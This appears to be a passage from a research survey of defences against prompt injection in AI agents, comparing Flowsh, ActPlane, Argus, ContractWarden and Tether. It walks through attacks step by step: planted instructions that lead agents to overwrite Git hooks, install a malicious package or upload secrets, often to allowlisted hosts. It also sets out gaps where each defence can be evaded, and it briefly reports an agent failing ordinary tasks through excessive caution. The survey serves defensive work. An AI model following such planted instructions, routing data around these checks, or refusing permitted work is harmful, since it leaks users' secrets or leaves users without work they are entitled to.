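The first set has 17 knowledge tasks that the team wrote, such as scheduling a meeting from emails, sorting bug reports and comparing published research with a private project. The agent worked in a simulated environment with imitations of Microsoft's and GitHub's services. Eleven tasks require the agent to read untrusted content, and the team made 19 attack cases from them. In 11 cases, the attacker tries to overwrite a file that will later run code, such as a Git hook. In the other eight, the attacker tries to send private data to an outside server.

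The second set is Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard test of work in the shell. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as 89 tasks, made and checked by people, in fields such as software engineering, data science and system administration. Each task comes with a container to work in and automatic tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. The set contains no attacks, so it measures how much a defence interferes with ordinary work.

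For the attack cases, Kim and colleagues assumed a "Byzantine adversary", who chooses a model's output, including its tool calls, as soon as the planted text enters the model's input. The attacker does not control the agent program, which continues to enforce its rules. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a related study of agents that use web browsers, explains why. Models differ in how well they resist injections, and attackers can adapt to get past that resistance, so a test with a real model's responses would not separate the model's protection from the defence's. The attack rates therefore show what a defence would permit if the model gave no protection, not how often GPT-6.2 Sol would obey an injection.

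Kim and colleagues compared five defences:

- The Lax sandbox permits everything.
- The Standard sandbox combines two Claude Code configurations. It protects the same files as the local sandbox and uses the list of permitted hosts from Anthropic's cloud environments, which includes code-hosting sites and cloud services.
- The Strict sandbox lets commands read files but not write any, and lets them contact only package repositories, which distribute software.
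- Naive IFC labels all shell output as untrusted and secret, because it cannot see what commands do.
- Flowsh applies its label rules. Kim and colleagues turned off its fixed lists of files and hosts, so the test does not show how much an allowlist would add to the labels.

Flowsh's policy let commands with an untrusted label write only to non-sensitive files in the working and temporary directories. It allowed a network request if everything the command had read was trusted, or if the data was public.

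The team ran the tasks once with an "ideal approver", which refuses every tool call that the planted text has influenced and allows all others, and once without an approver. In the runs with an approver, the Lax and Standard sandboxes requested approval before every shell command, because neither can guarantee that a command won't leak data. Naive IFC also requested approval before every command, while the Strict sandbox never did.

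### Results with an ideal approver

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive IFC | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

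Compared with the Lax sandbox, Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer approval requests on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. But the agent's task completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on the knowledge tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. Of the 181 Terminal-Bench runs the agent completed with Flowsh, only 29 involved any approval request.

Those ratios depend on a baseline that asks the user to approve every command, although people use sandboxes partly to avoid such requests. A user who let commands run freely inside the Standard sandbox would see far fewer than 5.7 requests per task, but couldn't be sure that no command was sending secrets to a permitted host. The ratios therefore show how many commands Flowsh can clear without asking the user, compared with a system that can clear none.

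Naive IFC is a more informative comparison because it also uses labels but cannot observe a command's effects. On Terminal-Bench, the agent completed as many tasks with Flowsh as with naive IFC, and Flowsh made less than a twentieth as many requests. On the knowledge tasks, Flowsh made only about a third fewer requests, but the agent completed many more tasks. Observing a command's effects is thus most useful when an agent does nearly all its work in the shell.

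Some of Flowsh's failures had little to do with its security rules. Its agent failed six of the 51 knowledge runs, each time because of the agent's own caution. It either did not open a link in an untrusted GitHub issue or restricted the network access of software it had downloaded. On Terminal-Bench, it failed 86 of 267 runs. In 44 of these, the agent also failed the same task all three times with the Lax sandbox. Another 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, which Flowsh does not allow. Those 21 runs could account for most of the 26-run gap between Flowsh and the Lax sandbox.

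No attack succeeded under any defence in this part of the experiment. The defences that required approval for every command were guaranteed this result because the approver never makes a mistake, so the number of approval requests before the attack was over is a better measure. With Flowsh, the planted text reached the model in 45 runs, and in 39 of them the first approval request concerned the attack. The approver saw an average of 1.2 requests before the attack was over, compared with 4.1 for the Lax sandbox and 3.5 for the Standard one.

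Fewer requests might reduce the inattention that Anthropic reported, but no people took part in the experiment. It assumed an ideal approver, which is as generous as the assumption Kolluri and colleagues made. Someone who approves everything out of habit would also approve Flowsh's one important request. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the details Flowsh can provide, such as the files affected or the source of the data, lead to better decisions. This is also untested when a second model does the approving.

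### Results without approvals

When nobody was available to ask, the sandboxes allowed whatever their fixed rules permitted, while Naive IFC and Flowsh blocked anything they could not clear. The attack figures exclude runs in which the planted text never reached the model.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
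| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| Naive IFC | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

Flowsh completed more tasks than either of the other defences that stopped every attack. On Terminal-Bench, it scored only six percentage points lower without an approver than with one, because few of those tasks required approval.

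The Standard sandbox did surprisingly well. Its agent completed more of the knowledge tasks than Flowsh's, and the three successful attack runs all repeated one attack, which wrote a configuration file for editor tasks. A company might reasonably conclude that fixing that one weakness would be better than adopting labels.

However, the attacks were easy for the Standard sandbox to stop. In all eight data-theft cases, the attacker sent the data to their own server, which an allowlist of well-known hosts blocks. The Claude Cowork incident involved a permitted host, but none of these attacks tried one. Flowsh's policy would refuse to send secret data from an untrusted context to any host, so a broader set of attacks would probably have widened the difference between Flowsh and the Standard sandbox.

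Flowsh's average also hides a sharp division between kinds of task. Kim and colleagues grouped the knowledge tasks by the labels of the data they require:

| Data the task requires | Runs | Completed with an ideal approver | Requests per completed task | Completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted and public | 3 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Trusted, some of it secret | 15 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
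| Public, some of it untrusted | 6 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Some untrusted and some secret | 27 | 77.8% | 2.48 | 22.2% |

All the approval requests and failures came from tasks that mix untrusted and secret data. Without approvals, the agent completed these tasks in only six of 27 runs. In most of the failed runs, Flowsh blocked a network request because the destination was not allowed to receive the data, or the agent program blocked an MCP call that needed approval. In one run, the agent took a meeting date from an email that the invitees were not allowed to read. It asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation.

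Under Willison's lethal trifecta, these tasks are the most dangerous, so it is reasonable for the rules to intervene there. But they are also ordinary office work. The overall averages of 1.2 requests and 58.8% completion depend on how many such tasks the team included. Someone who spends the day using a private database to answer customers' emails should expect results closer to the last row.

### What the policy trusts

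The policy scored perfectly on trusted secrets because it is a form of robust declassification, which lets secrets out of a trusted context. In the build-script example, Flowsh would record that the folder contained a confidential file. If that file had a trusted label, like the private project files in the tests, the policy would still allow the upload. The experiment therefore provides evidence about prompt injection, but almost none about accidental leaks from trusted data.

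Flowsh can enforce a stricter rule that removes the exception for trusted data. Kim and colleagues explain that this would let Flowsh detect leaks caused by the model's own mistakes. They expect the stricter rule to require more approvals and reduce the number of tasks an agent could complete alone, but they did not measure either effect. The effects could be considerable, because five of the 17 tasks used trusted secrets and ran without any approval requests under the lenient rule.

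The policy also depends on the labels that people assign to hosts. In the tests, data from package repositories was trusted. If a repository supplied a malicious package of the kind that worried Willison, Flowsh would label it trusted, and a command running it could send out a secret if its other inputs were also trusted. None of the 19 attacks came through a package repository.

Integrity labels on files have a similar limit. The policy lets an untrusted command change most files in the working directory, since a coding agent could do little otherwise. It protects Git hooks and editor tasks by name, but a user may later run an ordinary source file that the agent changed. Within Flowsh, that file keeps its untrusted label and any command that runs it also gets the label, but the label has no effect if the user runs the file outside Flowsh.

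### Tasks made by Flowsh's designers

Kim and colleagues had good reason to write their own tasks, because testing Flowsh requires both a shell and attacks. AgentDojo lacks a shell, and Terminal-Bench lacks attacks. Other collections cover only programming, or include many attacks that Flowsh was not designed to stop, such as malicious instructions in a tool's description.

Still, the same team designed the defence, the tasks, the attacks and the labels. They labelled the files for each knowledge task according to what it involved. For fixing a GitHub issue, for instance, they marked the project as trusted and readable by the user and the engineering team. A company would have to label thousands of files before knowing what its agents would do with them. By default, Flowsh treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. This prevents unlabelled secrets from being treated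 as public, but a large collection of unlabelled files would probably lead to many more requests than the experiment recorded.

The tests used only one model, and the 51 knowledge runs are repetitions of 17 tasks. Those tasks include six pairs that differ mainly in whether the agent reads something untrusted. The percentages are therefore not precise estimates for office work in general. The finding that no attack succeeded is more reliable than the completion rates, because decisions followed fixed rules and the attacker already controlled the model's output.

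Terminal-Bench comes from outside the team, so it is a fairer test of how much Flowsh interferes with shell work. But Kim and colleagues labelled its task files as trusted and public, so there were few secrets to protect and Flowsh needed to intervene less often. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises existing tests of this kind because their tasks often differ from what developers do.

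### Time and tokens

Kim and colleagues ran nine short shell commands that combined reading, writing and network requests. The commands took 412 to 982 milliseconds with Flowsh and 61 to 78 milliseconds in the Lax sandbox. Flowsh spent most of the extra time identifying the files that each command had read and looking up their labels. Commands that contacted the network took longer because Flowsh also had to do this before forwarding the request. Preparing the next sandbox in advance could save some time.

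The delay matters less over a whole task, since the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. With an ideal approver, the typical completed knowledge task took 64.7 seconds instead of 52.0, and the typical Terminal-Bench task took 125.5 seconds instead of 93.7. Across both sets and both approval settings, Flowsh's agent took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. The extra tokens come mostly from instructions about labels and variables, which the agent program includes in every call to the model.

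An extra 13 seconds is worthwhile for a person who would otherwise answer six or seven approval requests. It is less worthwhile for a company that runs agents unattended and pays for each token, though the company would get protection that the Lax sandbox does not offer.

### One label per host and per file

Flowsh gives each host a single label, although a site such as GitHub holds public and private code, written by both colleagues and strangers. In the tests, everything downloaded from GitHub counted as untrusted and public. A private file fetched from there with the user's credentials would therefore have had no limit on who could read it. If the user labelled the whole site as secret instead, its public code would become hard to share.

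Zverev and colleagues make the same objection to labelling whole websites, because a shop's page may contain the shop's own text, reviews by strangers and the customer's saved card number. Their browser system, SPIDES, relies on the operators of trusted sites to label the separate parts of a page, so that the agent can read the product's name while the review and the card number remain hidden. On 56 ordinary tasks across 28 simulated websites, agents with SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1%, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. However, website operators have little reason to add and maintain the labels until many agents use them.

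Kim and colleagues suggest two additions that are not in the prototype. Flowsh could accept labels from trusted sites, or it could infer them from the credentials in a request. For example, a request that includes a token for a private repository is likely to return private data.

A single label per file causes similar problems. If a report contains one confidential figure, Flowsh treats every sentence in it as confidential. Tracking data inside each program would be more precise, but programs in different languages would need different tools, and tracking data at run time would slow the programs down.

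Flowsh's sandbox also rules out some common kinds of work. An agent cannot start a web server with one command and test it with the next, because Flowsh stops the server when the first command ends. Programs started by different commands can communicate only through files or the proxy. The proxy handles only TCP, so programs that need UDP do not work, including those that use HTTP/3 or send their own DNS queries. To support any of these, Flowsh would have to monitor another channel and label whatever passed through it.

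## Experiments with data tracking in the operating-system kernel

Flowsh gives every process in a shell command the same label and stops them all when the command ends. Other research systems follow individual processes and files for as long as the agent runs. Most of these cover the agent program as well as its commands, and most use eBPF, as Flowsh does.

### Earlier systems with labels

Data tracking in the kernel is older than AI agents. LOMAC, a Linux extension from around 2000, gave files and processes integrity levels and lowered a process's level when it read less trusted data. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* described a kernel that enforced labels when processes communicated. HiStar labelled kernel objects such as threads and memory segments. Flume labelled ordinary Linux processes, and *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* notes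 that it could protect real web applications. TaintDroid tracked private data at a finer scale, through the variables of Android apps.

Flume does not let a process read a confidential file while it has a public connection open. This is safe but restrictive, because many programs open a connection when they start and use it only occasionally. They would have to close the connection or do without the file. Most of the newer systems that block leaks allow the read, mark the process and check again when data is about to leave.

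### ActPlane

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, began with the rules that developers already write for their agents. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular GitHub projects and divided them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were policies that required or forbade something. A language model did the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100. The policies differ in what a program would need to do to enforce them:

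| What enforcement requires | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Judging reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| Inspecting the contents of files | 38% |
| Observing a single event, such as a command or a file access | 29% |
| Remembering earlier events | 16% |

Although the last group is the smallest, 81% of the projects had at least one policy in it. Under one such policy, data read from a project's password file must not reach the network. Most of the others concern the order of work, such as running the tests before committing a change. When an AI agent translated the 607 policies in the last two groups into ActPlane's rule language, network operations accounted for less than 1% of the checks. The study therefore shows that developers want rules that depend on earlier actions, but gives little evidence of how often they want such rules to protect secrets.

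An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation to watch for, and a response. A compiler turns the rules into compact tables that an eBPF program consults inside the kernel. For the password file, enforcement works like this:

1. A process reads the file and acquires its label.
2. The label passes to any process it starts and any file it writes.
3. Another process that reads one of those files acquires the label too.
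4. If a labelled process tries to connect to an outside host, the kernel refuses.
5. The agent receives the reason for the refusal, written in ordinary language.

A rule can also stop the offending process or just notify the agent. Labels accumulate, and ordinary work never removes them, but whoever wrote a rule can disable it and clear its labels.

The agent can write rules for itself, which is useful because many policies depend on the project. For example, a kernel cannot interpret "run the tests" until someone specifies the command. An agent under attack could write useless rules, so Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add to those rules but cannot weaken them.

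To test ActPlane, researchers had an AI agent produce five recordings of coding work for each of 38 policies. Two recordings followed the policy, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each recording to an agent under five defences and let the agent continue for up to five steps. A language model then judged whether the agent had ended up complying with the policy.

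| Defence | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant recordings handled correctly (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. The ratio was 2.1 against FIDES and 3.2 against a version of ActPlane without explanations. FIDES and the other two tool-call defences did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but detected almost none of those that began with a harmless-looking file. This is good evidence that checking tool calls misses what happens inside a command. However, the comparison is a poor test of FIDES as a defence against leaks, because 18 of the 38 policies depended on earlier events, often on their order, and FIDES's labels do not record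 order.

The explanations greatly improved compliance but hardly affected detection. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with them and 75.4% without. Without an explanation, the agent usually failed to find a permitted way to continue, which counted as a failure here. When the goal is to protect a secret, however, a refused connection is a success even if the agent never understands the refusal. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 compliant recordings when it gave explanations, while the silent version did so with only one. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of those 18 errors.

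A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that ask for something unsafe, such as sending out credentials. Before each task, a model wrote rules based on the task's description. The unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. In 58 tasks, the model wrote no rules because the description contained nothing that the kernel could watch for. The 28 misses included harmful chat messages, unsafe text in files, and uploads or database changes inside another service. The uploads are the most worrying for secrets, because the model had written a suitable rule but the data took a path that ActPlane did not monitor.

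With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. These runs triggered no rules, so the figures exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

Zheng and colleagues exclude side channels, attacks on the kernel and the contents of files. A rule that names a program also fails if the agent writes its own substitute, although ActPlane would still detect the substitute's file and network operations.

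### Argus

ActPlane needs someone to write rules in advance. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, which instead derives permissions from the user's request. Argus reads the agent's messages to its model before they are encrypted, and accepts text as the user's only if the same text arrived through the keyboard, the command line or another approved input. A language model then lists the files and hosts that the request names. Argus discards any that do not appear word for word in the request, so a web page cannot add a destination.

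Argus allows most file reads and changes in the working directory. It pauses a process that tries to send data over the network, change files elsewhere or delete files that existed before the session, unless the request or a fixed list already permits the operation. If Argus rejects the operation, it kills only that process and any processes it started. The agent sees that a command failed and can try something else.

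Argus tracks secrets starting from a list of sensitive files, such as private keys and cloud credentials. It marks any process that opens one. The mark spreads to any file the process opens for writing, any child process, and any process that reads its output through a pipe. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent follows a planted instruction to upload a cloud credential. One command reads the credential and pipes it to a second command, which tries to contact an outside server. Argus holds the connection because the second command was marked when it read from the pipe, even though it never opened the credential file.

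A marked process may send data only to destinations derived from the user's request. Even a package repository on the administrator's allowlist no longer qualifies automatically. This would help against a leak like the one from Claude Cowork, where the attacker used a permitted host. However, a separate model, the auditor, reviews the connection and can approve a destination the user never named.

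The agent receives a command's output through a pipe. If the command read a secret, its output marks the agent, and every command the agent starts during the rest of the session inherits the mark. Argus has to mark these later commands because the model could copy the secret into the text of its next command, which would look to the kernel like an ordinary new process.

The drawback is label creep across the whole agent. Once the agent has read a password file, it needs the auditor's approval to install a software package, even if the package has nothing to do with the password. Argus stores the auditor's verdicts so that it doesn't have to send every identical operation for review, but one mistaken approval could then cover later requests to the same host.

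Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on ORBIT, a benchmark they built with 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. The agent worked in a real shell, and they judged success by physical evidence, such as a file or a network request, rather than by Argus's own alerts. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
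|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus lowered the agents' task completion by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. It worked best against conspicuous attacks. With GPT-5.1, the success rate fell from 100% to zero for attacks that ran the attacker's commands, and from 100% to 26.7% for credential theft. Attacks that used search results to redirect information still succeeded 80% of the time. Their searches and web requests resembled normal work, so the decision depended more on the auditor. The auditor was GPT-4.1 mini, which is smaller than any of the models the agents used, and a stronger one might do better.

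In another group of attacks, the malicious instruction was part of the user's own request. GPT-5.1 carried out 93.3% of these despite Argus. Deriving permissions from the request offers little protection when an attacker has influenced it, as in Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee.

Kashyap and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the same attacks with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. CaMeL stopped every attack in the AgentDojo rerun described earlier, so its result here may be partly due to the difficulty of adapting it to a shell.

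### Agent-Warden, ContractWarden and Tether

Three further systems differ mainly in what they do with a mark. Cui, Gu and colleagues built the first two. *Agent-Warden* (2026) only records where data went, while *ContractWarden* (2026) prevents marked processes from using the network. *Tether*, from Google DeepMind and others, lets a command run on a temporary copy of the files and then keeps or discards the result.

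| System | What it tracks | When it checks | Do marks survive a restart? | Can someone approve an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden | The agent's influence on processes and ordinary files | Never; it only records | No | It blocks nothing |
| ContractWarden | Files that a person has listed, and whatever processes derive from them | At each file access, and when a process creates a connection, connects or sends | Probably not | Not during a task |
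| Tether | A label for each file and for the agent's context | Before each network request, and before keeping file changes | Not described | Not yet |

Agent-Warden's marks show that the agent may have influenced something, not that it is secret. If the agent writes a file and an unrelated program later reads it, Agent-Warden links the two. In the main test, the agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring program then read it. A tracing tool inside the agent program could follow this chain only as far as the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on two kinds of processor, and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time.

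Cohen and colleagues recommended a similar record. Agent-Warden could show afterwards that a host program had read a file written by the agent, but could not prevent the read. The marks on files exist only in the kernel's memory, so they disappear when the computer restarts and can also disappear when the kernel runs short of memory. Agent-Warden does not track network connections or files that a program maps directly into memory.

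When a process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them. An unnecessary mark just adds a misleading link in a system that only keeps records, but it would stop legitimate work in one that blocks actions. ContractWarden does not spread marks this way.

In ContractWarden, a person sorts the listed files into three groups: those the agent may use freely, those it may not open, and those it may read but not send out. A language model can suggest the sorting, but the person must confirm every choice. ContractWarden starts the task paused and releases it only once the rules are in place, so no command can run before then.

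A process that reads a file from the third group loses access to the outside network. The restriction spreads through files, pipes and local sockets. ContractWarden checks each attempt to send, as well as each new connection, because a process could open a connection first and read the secret afterwards. Unlike Flume, it still lets such a process use the file locally.

The restriction applies to every outside destination, and nobody can lift it during the task. A process that is already marked stays restricted even if the rule is deleted. An agent that relies on a cloud model should lose access to that model once it reads such a file, or the output of a command that read it, because a prompt also sends data to another company. That would be very inconvenient, but it might be the right result for Roy's unpublished source files.

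Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, and it passed all 570 runs. The tests covered cases such as passing a secret through a second process or using an existing connection. They used fixed sequences of operations rather than an AI agent, so they show that the mechanism behaves as designed but don't measure how many tasks an agent could finish.

Cui and colleagues also ran ActPlane once on each property. It passed nine, partly met four and failed three. Two were unsupported and one was not comparable. One reason ActPlane did not pass more was that it had no check at the moment of sending. The properties came from ContractWarden's own goals, and they caution that the other ten results are not general failures of ActPlane.

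Their speed measurements are more useful because both systems ran the same file operations. ContractWarden added about 12% to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer. ActPlane added 33% to 61% in the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical computer. These figures are far higher than those Zheng and colleagues reported because the test did almost nothing except open, read and close files, whereas an agent spends much more of its time waiting for its model.

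Tether works outside the kernel, using a standard tool that traces a program's requests to the operating system. Like Flowsh, it holds file changes in a temporary layer and pauses network requests at a proxy. Its main example is a company inventory that must not leave the computer. The agent first uploads a harmless report, then copies the inventory into the report and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report has acquired the inventory's label. The copy does not change the label on the agent's context, because the agent has not seen the contents. If a command prints the inventory, the context takes on the inventory's label.

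The rules are written in Lean, the proof checker also used to verify the LLMbda theorems. Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, proved that under the policy used in their tests, data labelled "secret" can never reach an outside host, however many steps the agent takes. The proof covers abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", so it holds only if Tether translates each program's behaviour into the right actions. The team tested that translation separately and fixed gaps it found. Like FIDES, Tether cannot rule out leaks through an agent's decisions.

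The tests replayed recordings of agents doing software and system administration work, some with a hidden harmful goal. Tether stopped all 344 harmful recordings within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 17 of the false alarms, a command such as a text search across the whole disk had opened a secret file, and Tether could not determine whether the agent had used any of the contents.

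For comparison, Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the harmful recordings and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether (3.5%) but caught only 89.2% of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects were not visible in the command line.

Tether would probably perform worse in everyday use than in this experiment, for two reasons. First, the experiment excluded recordings with background programs, database operations or anything else that Tether does not model. Tether can block such operations, but many ordinary tasks need them. Second, the team refined the policy by running it on recordings from the benchmarks and correcting rules that blocked too much. A company would have to apply its policy to work that nobody had used to adjust it.

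Tether currently blocks a forbidden action without offering the user a choice, and it decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. Flowsh keeps its labels on disk and lets the user approve exceptions, so it is closer to being usable for ordinary work over several days.

### What the kernel cannot see

The kernel can observe the agent program reading one command's output and later starting another command. It cannot observe how the model produced the second command, which often happens on another company's servers. The second command might contain a disguised copy of a secret from that output, or it might have nothing to do with it. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's output came from which input, so kernel tracking has the same problem as tracking at the tool call.

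Asbestos partly solved this problem for ordinary programs by letting one process keep separate, isolated contexts for different users, so that serving one user did not mix that user's data with other users' data. The nearest equivalent for language models would be separate agents with separate prompts, but Argus follows only one agent's family of processes and cannot connect actions across agents that run independently.

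*AgentKernel* (2026) discusses labeling each item in the agent's memory instead of the whole session. This makes the method much more usable, but an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, and an item might then get too weak a label.

A kernel tracker also marks data without interpreting its content. This helps when a program compresses or encrypts a secret, because the mark follows the data in any form. But if an employee pastes a password into an unlabelled file, the password carries no mark. A kernel tracker would also mark everything that Roy's compiler prints after reading a protected file, so the marks would not determine which error messages the agent may see.

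Recipients are also hard to identify from the kernel. Emails to the right colleague and the wrong one may go to the same mail server over the same encrypted connection. A kernel check can stop a marked process from contacting that server at all, but a system needs the recipient's name to allow one message and refuse the other, and that name is available in the tool call.

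## One secret followed through a chain of tools

Kernel tracking and tool-call checks cover different parts of a chain of tools, and a secret may leak at a point neither covers. Two published examples make it possible to follow one secret from call to call.

### The comparison with acme.pdf

The malicious comparison tool mentioned earlier comes from a longer example by Kim and colleagues. A user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with the user's project, whose design document, `doc/design.md`, is confidential. One of the papers the agent finds, `acme.pdf`, contains the attacker's instructions, and the malicious tool is a package called acme-compare.

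This example is hypothetical, but the Flowsh tests included a similar task. That task labelled web pages as untrusted and public, and the project's documents as trusted and readable by the user and the research team. The table applies these labels to the example, assuming that the model reads every result itself, and gives the outcome under each of the example's four defences.

| Call | Context label afterwards | Approval of every command | Lax sandbox | Strict sandbox | Flowsh |
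|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web and download `acme.pdf` | (untrusted, public) | User approves | Allowed | Untrusted sites blocked | Allowed |
| Read `doc/design.md` | (untrusted, {User, research}) | No shell command to approve | Allowed | Confidential files blocked | Allowed |
| Extract the text of `acme.pdf` | No change | User approves | Allowed | No paper to read | Allowed |
| Install acme-compare | No change | User approves | Allowed | Attack fails | Asks the user |
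| Run acme-compare on `doc/design.md` | No change | User approves, and the document leaks | Allowed, and the document leaks | Attack fails | Asks the user |

The strict sandbox stops the attack, but it also stops the user's task, because the agent can't open the papers or the project. In the tests, the sandbox of the same name was less strict and let commands read any file.

Flowsh allows the agent to read the design document because its rules restrict where data goes, not what the agent reads. The read still changes the context label. The web results had already made the context untrusted, and the document now limits who may receive anything derived from it:

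(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, {User, research}) = (untrusted, {User, research})

The attacker's instructions reach the model in the next call, when the agent extracts the text of the PDF. The label stays the same because the context was already untrusted, so Flowsh does not have to detect the attack or when it arrived.

Under the policy from the tests, installing the package breaks two rules. The install command starts with an untrusted and secret label, and the package repository is not among the permitted readers. The tests labelled package repositories as trusted, but that label covers only data that comes from a repository, not data sent to it. The install would also write to `.local`, a directory that commands with an untrusted label may not change. Flowsh can tell the user both that confidential information might leak and that protected files would change.

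If the user mistakes the package for a genuine tool and approves the install, the document is still safe at that point, because each approval covers only one command. When acme-compare tries to contact the attacker's server, Flowsh blocks the request unless the user approves that transfer too.

The order of the calls affects which prompts the user sees. If the agent had read the PDF before the design document, its context would have been untrusted but public at the time of the install. Flowsh would have allowed the request to the repository and prompted the user only about the change to `.local`. The final transfer would still have needed approval, because acme-compare has to open the design document to steal it.

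These outcomes follow from Flowsh's rules, but nobody has tested this exact attack. In the closest test, the attacker tried to send a project file directly to an outside server without installing anything, and Flowsh stopped it.

Asking the user to approve each command fails in the example because the user sees the command's text but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to approval requests of this kind. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

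Reviewing the agent's finished work may not reveal the leak either. Dhanorkar (2026) points out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Similarly, acme-compare could send the document to the attacker and still produce a good comparison.

### A credential in an archive

Kashyap and colleagues describe a shorter chain to explain why Argus tracks data between operations. The agent reads a credential, puts it in an archive and uploads the archive to a host on the administrator's allowlist.

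| Step | Why it passes a check on that step alone | What Argus's tracking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the credential | Argus lets file reads go ahead and judges them afterwards | Marks the process that read it |
| Create the archive | The agent may write files in its working directory | Marks the archive |
| Upload the archive | The host is on the allowlist | Marks the uploading process and holds the connection for review |

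A check on the context label could miss this chain, as it could miss the build script described earlier, because one script could read, archive and upload the secret without printing anything. Checking each step separately also fails to show that the steps are connected. Argus's marks link them, so the upload is no longer allowed just because the host is on the allowlist.

After this deterministic tracking, Argus passes the decision to its auditor, a language model whose judgement is not deterministic. The auditor receives the user's request, the chain of processes and a list of the sensitive files involved. Argus allows the upload only if the auditor approves it and rates its own confidence at 0.7 or higher.

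The chain can also succeed if the user's request names the host, because Argus lets marked processes send data to destinations taken from the request. If the user had asked the agent to upload test results to that host, an archive containing the credential could go there too, without review by the auditor. Flowsh would be stricter, because it gives an unlabelled credential file a restrictive label by default, and naming the host in the request would not change that label.

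### The links where protection fails

The two examples cover only some of the points where a chain of tools can lose its protection. The table adds others from the documentation, incidents and experiments in earlier sections.

| Link | What fails | What may cover it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data passes through a file or child process | A check on the context label, if the model never reads the data | Labels on files and processes, as in Flowsh and Argus | Experiments |
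| A tool runs outside the sandbox | The sandbox's file and network limits | A label check on the tool call, or a boundary around the whole agent | Vendors' documentation |
| A permitted host offers many functions | The allowlist | A proxy that also checks the account, or a rule about who may read the data | A demonstrated leak that the vendor fixed |
| A trusted program later acts on a file the agent wrote | Limits on where the agent may write | Protected paths, or a record of the file's origin that the other program checks | Demonstrated escapes, most of them fixed, and one experiment |
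| Someone assigns a wrong label | Every rule that uses the label | A sandbox, whose limits do not depend on labels | Documentation, and incidents of misplaced trust |
| Label creep | The distinction between harmful and harmless actions | Hidden variables, finer labels or deliberate declassification | Experiments and a simulation |

Vendors themselves describe the gap left by tools outside the sandbox, which is good evidence that it exists, but their descriptions don't show how often data leaves that way. A boundary around the whole agent closes part of the gap, but a remote MCP server would still be outside it. Microsoft applies its label policies to both local tools and remote MCP servers, although for the shell such a check covers only the command's text.

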